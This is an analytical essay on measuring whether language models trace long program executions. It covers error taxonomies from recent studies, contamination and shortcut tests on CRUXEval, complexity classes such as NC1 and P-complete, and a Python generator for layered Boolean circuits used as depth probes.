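If length were the main cause, most errors should be ones that many steps make more likely, such as losing track of a loop. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) examined the written reasoning behind wrong predictions. The study tested DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet on 427 Python programs from HumanEval+ (an extended version of HumanEval) and LiveCodeBench. Each program had five regular inputs, five edge inputs at the limits of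 what the program accepts, and two invalid ones. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the benchmark and the type of input.

Three of the researchers labelled each failure, and three others reviewed the labels. The table adds up their counts across the models and both benchmarks, leaving out the invalid inputs.

| Type of mistake | Example | Regular inputs | Edge inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
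| Computation | 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 = 9 | 191 | 479 |
| Indexing | Treating two neighbouring entries as one | 72 | 55 |
| Skipped statements | Leaving out updates inside a loop | 59 | 54 |
| Misreported output | Working out `aaayyyaba` but answering `aaayyyaab` | 50 | 66 |
| Unchecked facts or logic | Not checking whether 2,639 is prime | 36 | 63 |
| Control flow | Judging a false condition to be true | 35 | 54 |
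| Misread input | Getting the length of a string wrong | 26 | 71 |
| Built-in functions | Giving a wrong MD5 hash | 21 | 34 |
| Invented results | Making up large numbers | 5 | 29 |

Computation mistakes make up nearly half of all errors. The models failed almost twice as often on edge inputs, and computation mistakes account for about 70% of the increase. Skipped statements and indexing mistakes, which one would expect more of in longer loops, became slightly rarer. Edge inputs are often longer as well as more extreme (one contains a hundred pairs of brackets), but most of the added difficulty seems to come from the values. However, each failure has only one label, so an early arithmetic mistake could hide a later loop error.

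One HumanEval program builds a list with a factorial at every even position, so the numbers get larger as the loop runs longer. Claude calculated the even positions correctly up to 28, where the factorial has 30 digits, and then began making numbers up. A plot of accuracy against loop iterations would show this as a failure on a long run, but Claude might have made no errors over the same number of iterations with small values.

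Abdollahi and colleagues tested how much correct arithmetic would help by calculating the faulty expression in Python for 439 computation failures and giving the model the correct value to continue from. This fixed 258 of the failures. In the other 181, the model failed to use the value properly, made another mistake later, or had also misunderstood the program.

Tracking mistakes become more prominent when a model doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), models calculated MD5 hashes, which require many rounds of operations on four numbers. A "driver" carried the numbers from one round to the next, and a "worker" did the arithmetic. Most failures happened because the driver put the four numbers in the wrong order, or skipped or repeated a step. A jump from step 40 to step 48 kept recurring, which doesn't fit a constant chance of error at every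 step.

*Debugging code world models* identifies another kind of mistake that depends on the prompt. Its test programs had 8 to 128 lines, each of which rearranged the values of five variables. Code World Model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, mostly because it copied the next line of the program incorrectly. When the researcher supplied the correct line at every step and the model only had to update the variables, it was still right 90% of the time at 128 lines. The main problem was that the model couldn't reliably find its place in a long program, which might not happen in a loop with a short body.

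Source code complexity doesn't reliably predict failures either. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) found that success fell as its complexity measures rose. Abdollahi and colleagues found the opposite for cyclomatic complexity, which averaged 2.8 for failed programs and 4.1 for successful ones. Chen and colleagues found no consistent relationship.

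### Controls for a better experiment

The function `f` already comes close to varying the number of iterations alone. Its numbers stay small, its loop body has no branches, and the calls `f(3, 100)` and `f(3, 800)` differ by one character. The designer can choose starting values so that the answers at every length have two digits. It also helps to use the same mix of answers at each length, so that guessing works equally well. (The values of `f` eventually repeat, so it still takes a separate check to find out whether the model followed every pass.)

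Programs written for other purposes need more work. For abc310_e, every input could be the pair 01 repeated n times, so that each pair takes the same two branches. Writing the input as `"01" * n` keeps the prompt short, and reducing every variable modulo 100 after each pass keeps the numbers and the answer small. The versions with n = 101 and n = 501 then differ almost only in the number of passes. The output for this input has a simple formula, so this method would be more useful for a program whose output doesn't.

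Answer lengths are easy to equalize. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses only programs whose answer is a single digit. It also presents each computation both as a loop and as a series of separate statements. Both versions perform the same updates, but only the written-out version gets longer with each additional pass. If accuracy falls faster for that version, the length or layout of the code must be responsible for the difference.

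Keeping the prompt equally long but making the updates irrelevant can separate the effect of having to follow updates from the effect of reading a long prompt. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this method with short descriptions of people gaining, losing and exchanging points. The models had 16 tokens for a single answer, or 48 when a question asked about several people. In the control version, updates of the same size appeared in the same positions but applied to other people, so the correct answers were the starting values.

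On questions about four people, the 18 models averaged 23% on the real version and 52% on the control. The control average is low mainly because several models ran out of tokens before finishing their answers. Across all versions of this test, Llama 3.3 70B got 4 of 60 real items right but 53 of 60 controls, so the length of the prompt can't explain most of its failures. GPT-5.2 got all 60 right in both. The equivalent control for a program is a loop that updates `y` just as often but returns an unchanged `x`.

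An evaluator can also check whether a single pass gets harder later in the run by giving the model the correct state after pass 700 and asking for the state after pass 701, then doing the same for passes 10 and 11. If the model is equally accurate on both but still fails more often on long runs, the cause must be the number of passes or the growing text of the model's own working. Giving the model only the current state at each pass, as the dynamic scratchpad does, would help separate the two.

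Finally, the regression should give every program its own baseline, so that it compares each program with itself at different lengths. This avoids the problem with programs A and B. The regression should not also give each length its own baseline, because that would absorb the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

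## Checking whether the model traces the program or finds the answer another way

A model may get most of the long runs right even when the designer has controlled for the size of the numbers and the length of the prompt and answer. It may have followed every pass of the loop, but it may also have found a formula for the result, recognised a well-known algorithm and given its usual output, or memorised the item during training.

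A model can predict the output of a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in different ways. If it follows the loop, it does a thousand additions. If it uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, it does three operations, and if it recalls the answer from having seen the item before, it does none. All three methods give 500500, but only the first involves a long chain of dependent steps.

### Why output accuracy doesn't show the method

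If two methods give the same output for every input, no set of input-output pairs can distinguish them. For example, the loop from abc310_e, run on n copies of 01, prints n(n + 1). A perfect score on a million values of n would not show whether the model traced the loop or used the formula.

Wrong answers are more informative than correct ones, because different methods fail in different ways. So an evaluator can look for questions where one method gives a different answer from the others or can't work at all.

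How a model finds the answer matters less if the program has no shortcut. If the item is also new and its answer is hard to guess, a model that gets it right must have done roughly as many successive steps as the program's sequential depth, however it organised them. But designers can rarely prove that no shortcut exists, so the model's method is still worth checking.

### A test for each method

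Researchers can test for recall by keeping the program and changing the input so that the published answer becomes wrong. Small changes to an input often leave the output the same, so a new input alone isn't enough. The new run should also be about as long as the old one, or a drop in accuracy could have other causes.

To test for recognition, use a program that closely resembles a famous algorithm but does something slightly different. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, describe how a model may still answer with the fully sorted list after someone changes a loop bound in a sorting program. Here is a bubble sort that stops one pass too early:

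```python
def g(a):
    n = len(a)
    for i in range(n - 2):        # a correct sort needs n - 1
        for j in range(n - 1 - i):
            if a[j] > a[j + 1]:
                a[j], a[j + 1] = a[j + 1], a[j]
    return a
```

For `[5, 2, 4, 3, 1]`, the function returns `[2, 1, 3, 4, 5]`. The smallest number moves one place to the left on each pass, so moving it from the last position to the first takes four passes, and the function makes only three. The function fully sorts `[5, 2, 4, 1, 3]`, so that input would not expose a model that had merely recognised the algorithm. If La Malfa and colleagues had looked only at GPT-3.5's answers, they would not have noticed that it tended to write sorted lists without simulating the sort.

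An evaluator can test whether a model uses a formula by comparing its accuracy on two programs with equally long traces, only one of which has a known shortcut. For example, `f` with the modulus 1,000,000,007 has no known shortcut, but the same function without the `+ 1` has a closed form. A model that does much better without the `+ 1` is probably using the closed form. In the written condition, an evaluator can also count tokens, since a 300-token reply can't contain a thousand intermediate values.

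The evaluation also needs a test that can show the model is tracing the program. The values of `x` in `f(3, 5)` are 10, 0, 1, 2 and 5. An evaluator can start the model's reply with 10, 0, 7, which has an error in the third value, and let the model finish. Continuing from 7 gives 50 and then 77. If the model answers 77, its answer depends on the written values. If it answers 5, it either corrected the error or got the answer some other way.

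### New inputs for CRUXEval programs

Spiess and colleagues ran the recall test on a large scale. They made small changes to the inputs of 684 CRUXEval programs, such as altering an entry in a list, until each program had ten new inputs. They rejected repeated inputs but not repeated outputs. They tested 14 models on the original and new inputs. They also renamed variables, rewrote the code without changing what it does, and collected inputs that make the programs fail with an error.

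The 11 open models scored much lower than the three commercial ones, but most of their scores dropped only slightly on the new inputs. The table shows the commercial models' results, in per cent.

| Test | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 96.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| New inputs | 96.6 | 79.6 | 99.4 |
| Programs with all ten new inputs right | 82.8 | 56.1 | 97.2 |
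| Original inputs, variables renamed | 93.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |
| Original inputs, code rewritten | 87.9 | 76.4 | 95.8 |

GPT-5.2 had an overall accuracy of 79.6%. If its errors were spread evenly, it would have got all ten inputs right on only about 10% of the programs. It got all ten right on 56% of them, and averaged about 54% accuracy on the rest. Its errors were therefore concentrated in certain programs, as one would expect if some programs are too hard for it.

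Gemini's result suggests that it probably didn't get its high score by recalling published answers. The result doesn't show that Gemini traces long program runs, because CRUXEval has few of them.

### The reasoning setting behind GPT-5.2's drop

Spiess and colleagues interpret GPT-5.2's drop as brittleness and suggest that the smaller GPT-5 Nano may be more robust because its developers compressed it. The models' default reasoning settings offer a simpler explanation. The default effort is "none" for GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, *Using GPT-5.2*), medium for the GPT-5 family, which includes Nano (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025), and "high" for Gemini 3 Pro (Google, *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*).

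So GPT-5.2 answered without hidden reasoning, while the other two models could reason before they replied. The prompt also told models to output only the answer. GPT-5.2 was therefore tested in something close to the direct-answer condition, and the table doesn't compare the three models on equal terms. GPT-5.2's 79.6% on new inputs is quite good for a direct score, and well above GPT-4's direct score on the original inputs.

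The 99.1% is then the surprising number. Recall could explain it, since CRUXEval came out in January 2024 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025. But another result from Spiess and colleagues complicates this explanation. They added instructions about types and exceptions to the prompt, replaced one of its examples, and ran the same items again. GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones, so the gap shrank to 0.2 points.

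A model that had memorised the answers should still have had some advantage on the original inputs after a few changes to the instructions. Part of the decline came from GPT-5.2 predicting exceptions that didn't occur, but this affected only about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. Perhaps GPT-5.2 recalls the answers only when it sees the exact published prompt, or perhaps the first run on the original inputs differed in some unrecorded setting. Repeating both runs with the reasoning effort set explicitly would help decide between these explanations.

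*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) reports a score of 86.0% for GPT-5.2 on the original CRUXEval items, which also suggests that 99% is too high. However, the same study reports only 76.8% for Gemini 3, so its set-up may have lowered both scores. For now, GPT-5.2's drop is good evidence that its original score overstates its ability to answer directly, but weak evidence of memorisation.

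### Renamed variables, rewritten code and exceptions

Renaming a program's variables doesn't change its computation, so it wouldn't affect a model that traced perfectly. Spiess and colleagues replaced the variable names with common but unrelated ones from real Python projects. Most of the open models lost a few points. GPT-5.2 lost 23 points, but it lost about as much when only the prompt changed, so one can't attribute the drop to the names.

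Even a clear effect of renaming wouldn't prove that a model was guessing. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska point out that unhelpful names also make code harder for people to understand. A person can still trace a program while finding it harder to keep track of the variables. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to do best on code written by models from the same family, but familiar code may be easier to trace as well as to recognise.

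Rewriting the code can also add work for the model. Spiess and colleagues swapped operands and branches, converted `for` loops to `while` loops and inserted lines that have no effect. A `while` loop needs an explicit counter, which the model has to update on every pass.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report much larger drops from rewriting programs. When they moved the last one or two passes of a loop into separate lines after it, Gemini 3's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 100% to 29.6%. However, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original scores, whether they started at 33% or at 100%. This would happen if the rewrite worked on only about 30% of the programs and the rest counted as failures. The drops shouldn't count as evidence about tracing unless an analysis restricted to the rewritten programs confirms them.

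On inputs that cause errors, accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. With the original prompt, which asks for an output value and doesn't mention exceptions, GPT-5.2 named the right exception in 14.8% of cases. When Spiess and colleagues told it that the code might raise an exception and gave an example, that rose to 80.6%. Gemini 3 Pro went from 48.6% to 98.2%. In most of these cases, the models could evidently work out that the code would fail, but they often didn't report it when the prompt asked for a value.

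Spiess and colleagues compared accuracy with the number of decisions in each run. Across all 14 models, accuracy averaged 58.5% on runs with at most one decision and 33.7% on runs with more than 27. Errors in tracing would produce such a decline, whereas a model that looked up its answers should do about equally well on both. The evidence is weak, because the group with the most decisions contains only 75 programs, which may be harder in other ways. Gemini's accuracy didn't fall as the number of decisions rose, but it made so few errors that a handful of unusual programs could explain this.

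### Changing the rules of the language

A test can also separate tracing from habit by changing what the symbols mean. If the prompt defines `+` as subtraction, the values in `f(3, 5)` become 8, 63, 29, 32 and 13, but the number of steps stays the same. A model that follows the new rule answers 13, and one that uses the usual meaning answers 5.

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested this with a small C-like language whose rules they wrote out formally in the prompt. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". In the other, they replaced the operators and keywords with characters from a rarely used script. Models had to predict the final values of the variables. The best model reached about 90% accuracy under the normal rules, but accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules changed and the programs became more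 complex.

To find out whether models failed because these tasks take many steps, Marinov and colleagues asked them a simpler question, whether a program runs successfully and, if not, which rule it breaks. They took 491 valid programs and made five faulty versions of each, with errors such as a division by zero or a `break` outside a loop. They tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

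One of the best models was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. On human-written programs, using the coarser of two sets of formal rules, it scored 99% under the normal rules, 77% with swapped operators and 98% with new symbols. It could apply unfamiliar rules to unfamiliar symbols but had trouble when a familiar symbol had a new meaning, which is good evidence that habits from training interfered. Weaker models often had more trouble with the new symbols. On long, randomly generated programs, even this model fell from 89% under the normal rules to 58% with swapped operators and 68% with new symbols.

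Much of the drop in accuracy with exchanged operators may come from missing one kind of error, division by zero. Under the exchanged rules, a division by zero looks like `3045 * 0`, which is harmless in ordinary code. These errors make up a sixth of the items, so missing all of them would lower accuracy by about 17 points. Marinov and colleagues did find that accuracy fell on these items.

This task is a poor test of sequential computation. A `break` outside a loop is visible without running anything, and Marinov and colleagues say that a model should be able to judge validity without simulating the whole run. Failure under changed rules also doesn't show that a model doesn't trace ordinary programs, since a person asked to read every plus sign as a minus would sometimes make mistakes too. Success is more informative, because a model that predicts outputs correctly under new rules can't be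 repeating answers it learned under the old ones.

### What intermediate states add

Grading a written trace checks every step, but it shows how the model reached its answer only if the model used the states it reported.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts read the explanations models gave for their right answers on LiveCodeBench. Three experts independently labeled each explanation without knowing which model had written it. They found flawed reasoning behind 0.2% of the right answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, 10.3% from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and 55.1% from Llama 3.2 3B. So a right answer from a small model is often poor evidence that it traced the program correctly. A sound explanation is better evidence, but a model could still find the answer first and construct the explanation afterwards.

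Gao and colleagues asked separate questions about intermediate states. They collected 255 programs for 60 problems and used language models to write 243 questions about values that seemed easy to get wrong. When GPT-5 answered without writing out steps, it predicted every output correctly for 84.6% of the problems but answered only 19.0% of the state questions correctly. With written steps, it scored 87.9% on outputs and 64.9% on state questions.

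Gao and colleagues call this "superficial execution", but other results in the same table make that reading doubtful. When answering directly, Claude 3.7 showed the reverse pattern, scoring 12.1% on outputs and 61.9% on states. When the models wrote out their steps, seven of the eight scored between 63% and 68% on the state questions, although their output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. The narrow range of state scores suggests that some of the state questions are ambiguous or have wrong reference answers. The state questions are also in separate prompts from the output questions, as are the questions about variables inside a loop in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. A wrong answer to one of them therefore doesn't show how the model found the output.

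When a model answers directly, the evidence has to come from its internal activations. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations to recover the states of a robot controlled by a program. The classifiers recovered the states produced by the programs' true meaning better than those produced by altered meanings, such as a mirrored one, so the activations apparently carried information about the run. This doesn't show that the model used the information. To test that, a researcher would have to change the activations that encode one state and check whether the answer changes to match, as in the test that replaces a written 1 with a 7.

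### Does a shortcut count as understanding?

Gao and colleagues penalize shortcuts in their main score by multiplying the result for outputs by the result for intermediate states. A model that predicts the right output but not the right states therefore gets little credit.

There is a good case, though, that a shortcut is a fault in a benchmark meant to measure depth, not in the model that finds it. A programmer who sees a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n will use the formula, and most people would say that this shows a better understanding of the loop than adding the numbers one by one. Some questions can't be answered by tracing at all. In 36 of the runs that Spiess and colleagues collected, the program never stops, and a model can recognise this only by noticing that nothing in the loop will ever make it end. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 64% of these cases, even with the original prompt.

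This argument is convincing for a formula that the model derives from the code, because the formula changes with the code and so stays correct when someone edits a constant or a loop bound. It is not convincing for recall, which requires no understanding of the program. Recognising an algorithm deserves the same credit as deriving a formula only if the model has checked that the program implements that algorithm. A model that returns a sorted list for `g([5, 2, 4, 3, 1])` hasn't checked this, and it would be a poor tool for finding bugs, since faulty programs usually look much like correct ones.

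Tracing also matters in practice because many programs have no formula, and skill at finding shortcuts doesn't show how a model will do on those. That is a reason to test the model on such programs. When a model answers with a valid formula, the evaluator should still count the answer as correct and reclassify the item as shallow.

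## Building tests that require sequential depth

If an evaluator reclassifies every item with a shortcut as shallow, few deep items may remain, so it makes sense to build some. These can be probes, which are synthetic tests in which the designer can vary one property, here sequential depth, while keeping the others fixed. The obvious candidates all look like long chains of updates, but their known depths differ greatly.

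### Candidate tasks, from shallow to deep

Running sums and counters require the least sequential depth. They are in TC0, so a lack of depth is a poor explanation for a model's failure on a long sum or count.

A second candidate is to track five variables through a series of rearrangements.

```python
a, b, c, d, e = b, a, c, d, e
a, b, c, d, e = c, a, b, e, d
```

The question is which variable holds the original value of `a` after a thousand such lines. The relevant class is NC1, the problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits whose depth is proportional to log n and whose gates have at most two inputs. NC1 contains TC0 and lies inside the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory. *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, Barrington's 1986 thesis, proved that composing permutations (rearrangements) of five objects is NC1-complete, meaning every problem in NC1 reduces to it. The journal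 version is *Bounded-width polynomial-size branching programs recognize exactly those languages in NC1* (1989). If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no constant-depth method can compose every list of such permutations. The conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 is stronger than the conjecture that TC0 ≠ P, and both are unproven.

The proof turns a circuit into a list of permutations of five objects. Applied in order, they leave every object in place if the circuit outputs false and move all five in a cycle if it outputs true. The list for the AND of two conditions has four parts: the permutations for the first condition, those for the second, those that undo the first, and those that undo the second. If either condition is false, its parts do nothing and the other condition's parts cancel out. If both are true, the parts don't cancel, because the order of permutations matters, and for suitable cycles the result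 is again a cycle of all five objects. Each layer of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth d needs at most 4^d permutations, which is polynomial in n when d is proportional to log n.

The construction fails with three or four objects. Barrington showed that constant-depth circuits can compose permutations of that few objects if they have gates that count modulo a fixed number, and TC0 circuits can build those gates from majority gates.

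NC1-complete problems don't require much sequential depth, though. A solver can combine neighbouring pairs of permutations in parallel, reducing a thousand permutations to one in ten rounds. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with input length. For many machines, including counters, a constant number is enough. They also trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, including the one that composes permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy.

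With these learned shortcuts, accuracy dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. When the task was to decide whether a sequence had an odd number of ones, accuracy also dropped if the number of ones was unusual, as if the network had counted the ones and then looked up whether the total was odd. So a model that answers directly at familiar lengths and fails at longer ones may be failing because it wasn't trained on the longer lengths, rather than because it lacks depth.

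The third candidate is pointer following, in which a program repeats `i = q[i]`. It needs only logarithmic memory, enough to store the current position and a step counter. Barrington's thesis cites a proof by Cook and McKenzie that one version of this task, applying a given permutation a given number of times, is complete for the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory. The number of rounds needed still grows slowly with the number of steps, because each extra round of the doubling method for tables, described earlier for `f`, doubles the number of steps covered.

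*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) also proves a lower bound on the number of steps a single transformer layer must write out for a version of the task in which each step has its own table. The number must be at least proportional to the square root of n/(H × d × p), where n is the number of table entries, H the number of attention heads, d the length of the vectors and p the bits per number. For 32 heads, vectors of length 4,096 and 16 bits, H × d × p is about two million. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound is therefore below one step until the tables have millions of entries.

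The P-complete tasks are deeper, if the usual conjecture holds. They include evaluating a Boolean circuit (the circuit value problem) and running either a Turing machine or the cellular automaton Rule 110 for a number of steps given in unary. In Rule 110, a 0 becomes a 1 if its right-hand neighbour is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both neighbours are 1s. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes how to encode a Turing machine in the starting row. People originally thought this simulation needed exponentially many steps. That would not have proved P-completeness, because a reduction can't write an exponentially large step count in unary. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) gives a simulation that takes only polynomially many steps.

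The hard starting rows are specially constructed, with one pattern repeating to the left, another repeating to the right, and the machine's data in between. The theorem doesn't cover random rows. Short rows are certainly shallow, since eight cells have only 256 possible states. On long rows, a lookup table can skip some steps, but skipping ten already takes about two million entries, because a cell's value ten steps later depends on 21 cells.

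Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, proposed repeated squaring as a puzzle that a rich opponent shouldn't be able to solve faster by buying more computers. The solver must square a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large secret primes. They knew of no obvious way to parallelise this beyond small savings within each squaring. Rivest's group locked a time capsule with such a puzzle in 1999, and solvers had found the key by the time of the talk recorded in diyhpl.us' *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. Nobody has proved that the problem is P-complete, so a fast parallel method could exist even if NC is smaller than P.

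Anyone who knows the two prime factors of the modulus can skip most of the steps in repeated squaring. For example, squaring 2 a thousand times modulo 143 = 11 × 13 gives 2 raised to the power 2^1000, modulo 143. Only the remainder of the exponent after division by 10 × 12 = 120 matters. That remainder is 16, so the answer is 2^16 modulo 143, or 42. A model can easily factor any modulus small enough for it to multiply reliably, and with a modulus too large to factor, the task becomes a test of long multiplication. Repeated squaring is therefore a poor test of depth at either size.

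| Task | What theorists know | Growth in rounds for t steps |
|---|---|---|
| Running sums and counters | In TC0 | Constant, with majority gates |
| Permutations of five objects | NC1-complete | Like log t |
| Following pointers in a table | Logarithmic memory | Like log t, counting a look-up as one round |
| Circuits, Turing machines, Rule 110 | P-complete | Nearly in proportion to t, in the worst case |
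| Repeated squaring, large composite modulus | No known parallel method | In proportion to t |

The last column describes the best known methods.

### A long loop over a small state

Here is a pointer-following item that looks demanding.

```python
def walk(i, k):
    q = [0, 4, 7, 1, 6, 2, 8, 3, 5]    # q[0] is not used
    for _ in range(k):
        i = q[i]
    return i
```

`walk(1, 1000)` returns 1. Starting from 1, the values are 4, 6, 8, 5, 2, 7, 3 and then 1 again, so the table is a single cycle of length 8. Since 1,000 is a multiple of 8, a solver who knows this can get the answer without tracing the loop. A plot of accuracy against loop iterations would still count this item as 1,000 iterations.

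A larger table filled at random may help little, because the walk can still start repeating early. With 1,000 entries that may repeat, the walk typically returns to an earlier position after about 40 steps. If the table is a random permutation, the cycle through the starting point is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 1,000. A designer can force a single cycle longer than the walk so that no value repeats during the walk, but the doubling method still covers 1,000 steps in ten rounds.

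The general problem is that the state is small. Tables work for any loop whose variables have few enough combinations of values to list, even if each pass applies a different update, as with the permutations. A test that requires sequential depth needs a state with too many possible values to list, such as sixty true/false variables, which have about 10^18 combinations.

### A generator for layered circuits

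A layered Boolean circuit can have such a state, and the designer can choose its width and depth separately. The following steps generate one item.

1. Choose a width and a depth, and draw one random input bit for each position in the first layer.
2. For each new layer, make two shuffled copies of the layer before. The first gate reads the first entry of both copies, the second gate reads the second entry, and so on. Shuffle again if any gate would read the same value twice.
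3. Make each gate an XOR with probability one half, an AND with probability one quarter or an OR with probability one quarter. (XOR outputs 1 when its inputs differ.) Then negate the gate's output with probability one half.
4. Let the answer be the XOR of all the values in the last layer.
5. Run the circuit, then flip each input bit in turn and run it again. Discard the circuit if fewer than a quarter of the flips change the answer.
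6. Keep equally many circuits with the answers 0 and 1 for each width and depth.

This function carries out steps 2 to 4 and returns the program as a list of lines.

```python
import random

def make_circuit(width, depth):
    prev = [f"x{i}" for i in range(width)]
    lines = []
    for layer in range(1, depth + 1):
        while True:
            a = random.sample(prev, width)    # shuffled copies
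            b = random.sample(prev, width)
            if all(p != q for p, q in zip(a, b)):
                break
        new = []
        for i in range(width):
            op = random.choice("^^&|")
            neg = random.choice(["", "1 ^ "])
            lines.append(f"g{layer}_{i} = {neg}({a[i]} {op} {b[i]})")
            new.append(f"g{layer}_{i}")
        prev = new
    lines.append("answer = " + " ^ ".join(prev))
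    return lines
```

A typical line is `g3_5 = 1 ^ (g2_0 & g2_7)`.

Each gate reads only the previous layer, because random circuits whose wires reach far back are only logarithmically deep. The two shuffled copies ensure that every value before the last layer feeds exactly two gates, so none goes unused.

**Gate types.** Circuits built from XOR gates alone are shallow. The output depends only on whether some subset of the inputs contains an odd number of ones, and a solver can find that subset in few rounds by combining layers in pairs. Circuits that mix only AND and OR gates tend to settle on a single value. The share of ones stays the same on average from layer to layer, but it fluctuates by chance, and once all the gates in a layer output the same value, every later layer repeats it. In circuits 8 gates wide, this usually happens within 30 layers. The random negations in step 3 prevent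 it and also make 0 and 1 equally likely at every gate.

**Sensitivity.** Each value feeds two gates. When a value changes, an XOR gate always passes the change on, while an AND or OR gate does so only about half the time. With only AND and OR gates, one changed value changes one value in the next layer on average, and the change usually dies out after some layers. If half the gates are XOR, the average is 1.5, so changes tend to spread. They can still die out by chance in narrow circuits, so step 5 tests for this. Flipping an input tests every layer at once, because the change can reach the answer only by passing through all of them.

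**Guessing.** Random negation balances the generator's answers, but discarding circuits in step 5 can upset that balance, so step 6 restores it. A model that always outputs 1 then scores exactly 50% at every depth.

The number of layers is still only an upper bound on the sequential depth required. P-completeness means that some circuits are deep, but this generator may not produce them. Chip designers use programs that look for shallower equivalents of a circuit, and running such a program on every test item would catch some of the shortcuts.

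### The same work at different depths

The most useful comparison keeps the number of gates at 240 and varies the depth. "The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" (Liu et al.) makes a similar comparison with Sudoku. Solving many easy puzzles, whose blanks can be filled in independently, may take as much total computation as solving one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the easy ones.

| Width × depth | Gates | Operations in the final XOR | Rounds in total |
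|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 4 | 240 | 59 | 10 |
| 24 × 10 | 240 | 23 | 15 |
| 8 × 30 | 240 | 7 | 33 |

The total includes the rounds needed to combine the last layer's outputs in pairs. Asking for a single gate in the last layer would be simpler, but the comparison would not isolate depth. In the wide 60 × 4 circuit, that gate depends on at most 14 others, so the wide circuit would be easier because it required less work.

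The shapes still differ in other ways. In the wide circuit, a gate's inputs are on average 60 lines further up, compared with 8 lines in the narrow one, and the final XOR has more inputs. Both differences make the wide circuit harder, so they can't explain lower accuracy on the narrow, deep one. To measure how much the final XOR affects accuracy, an evaluator can give the model 60, 24 or 8 bits and ask only for their XOR.

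The 8 × 30 circuit also has a weakness, because each layer has only 256 possible states. A model could in principle build a table of what each layer does to every state, then combine the 30 tables in five rounds of look-ups. It would have to build new tables for each item, since every item has a new circuit. With two-input gates this saves nothing, because each look-up takes about nine rounds, so five take about 45, which is more than the circuit's 30 layers. But a transformer's attention might do a look-up in one layer. Making narrow circuits longer doesn't solve the problem, since Barrington proved that polynomial-size circuits of any fixed width solve only problems in NC1, which need only logarithmic depth. A larger version of the test avoids this by using wider circuits of 1,920 gates each, in the shapes 480 × 4, 192 × 10 and 64 × 30.

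### What a depth limit would look like

Suppose a model makes one mistake per 1,000 gates, and any mistake leaves it guessing the final answer. It gets all 240 gates right 79% of the time and guesses correctly in half of the other cases, so its accuracy is 89% regardless of the circuit's depth. A model that can fit only about ten layers of the circuit into a forward pass would show a different pattern, which the second row illustrates with invented numbers.

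| Cause of errors | 60 × 4 | 24 × 10 | 8 × 30 | 48 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mistake per 1,000 gates | 89% | 89% | 89% | 81% |
| Room for about ten layers | 95% | 70% | 50% | 70% |

The last column doubles the number of gates without adding depth. Accumulated errors depend on the number of gates, so they lower accuracy only in that column. A depth limit lowers accuracy from left to right across the first three shapes.

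Testing the same circuits with both direct answers and written steps makes the result much more convincing, because a depth limit should disappear once the model writes down each gate's value. There is good evidence of a depth limit if accuracy follows the second row for direct answers and the first row for written steps. If it follows the first row in both conditions, the errors have just accumulated. A drop with depth even when the model writes out its steps would need another explanation, such as replies that skip layers.

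The test works only if the model does well on the shallow circuit. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, large models that answered directly couldn't reliably add more than six numbers, so many will probably score at chance (50%) on all three shapes, which wouldn't show whether depth matters. In that case, the evaluator should reduce the number of gates until accuracy on the shallow shape is well above chance. Comfortably telling 60% accuracy from 50% takes about 400 circuits per shape, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points.

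Voting over several replies offers another check. If a model's written replies are right 89% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five replies is right 99% of the time. Voting can't overcome a depth limit, because it adds only one more layer of majority gates. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to prove that even polynomially many short chains of reasoning, each with a constant number of written tokens, can't solve certain graph problems that one long chain can. The proof assumes that TC0 doesn't contain all problems solvable in logarithmic memory.

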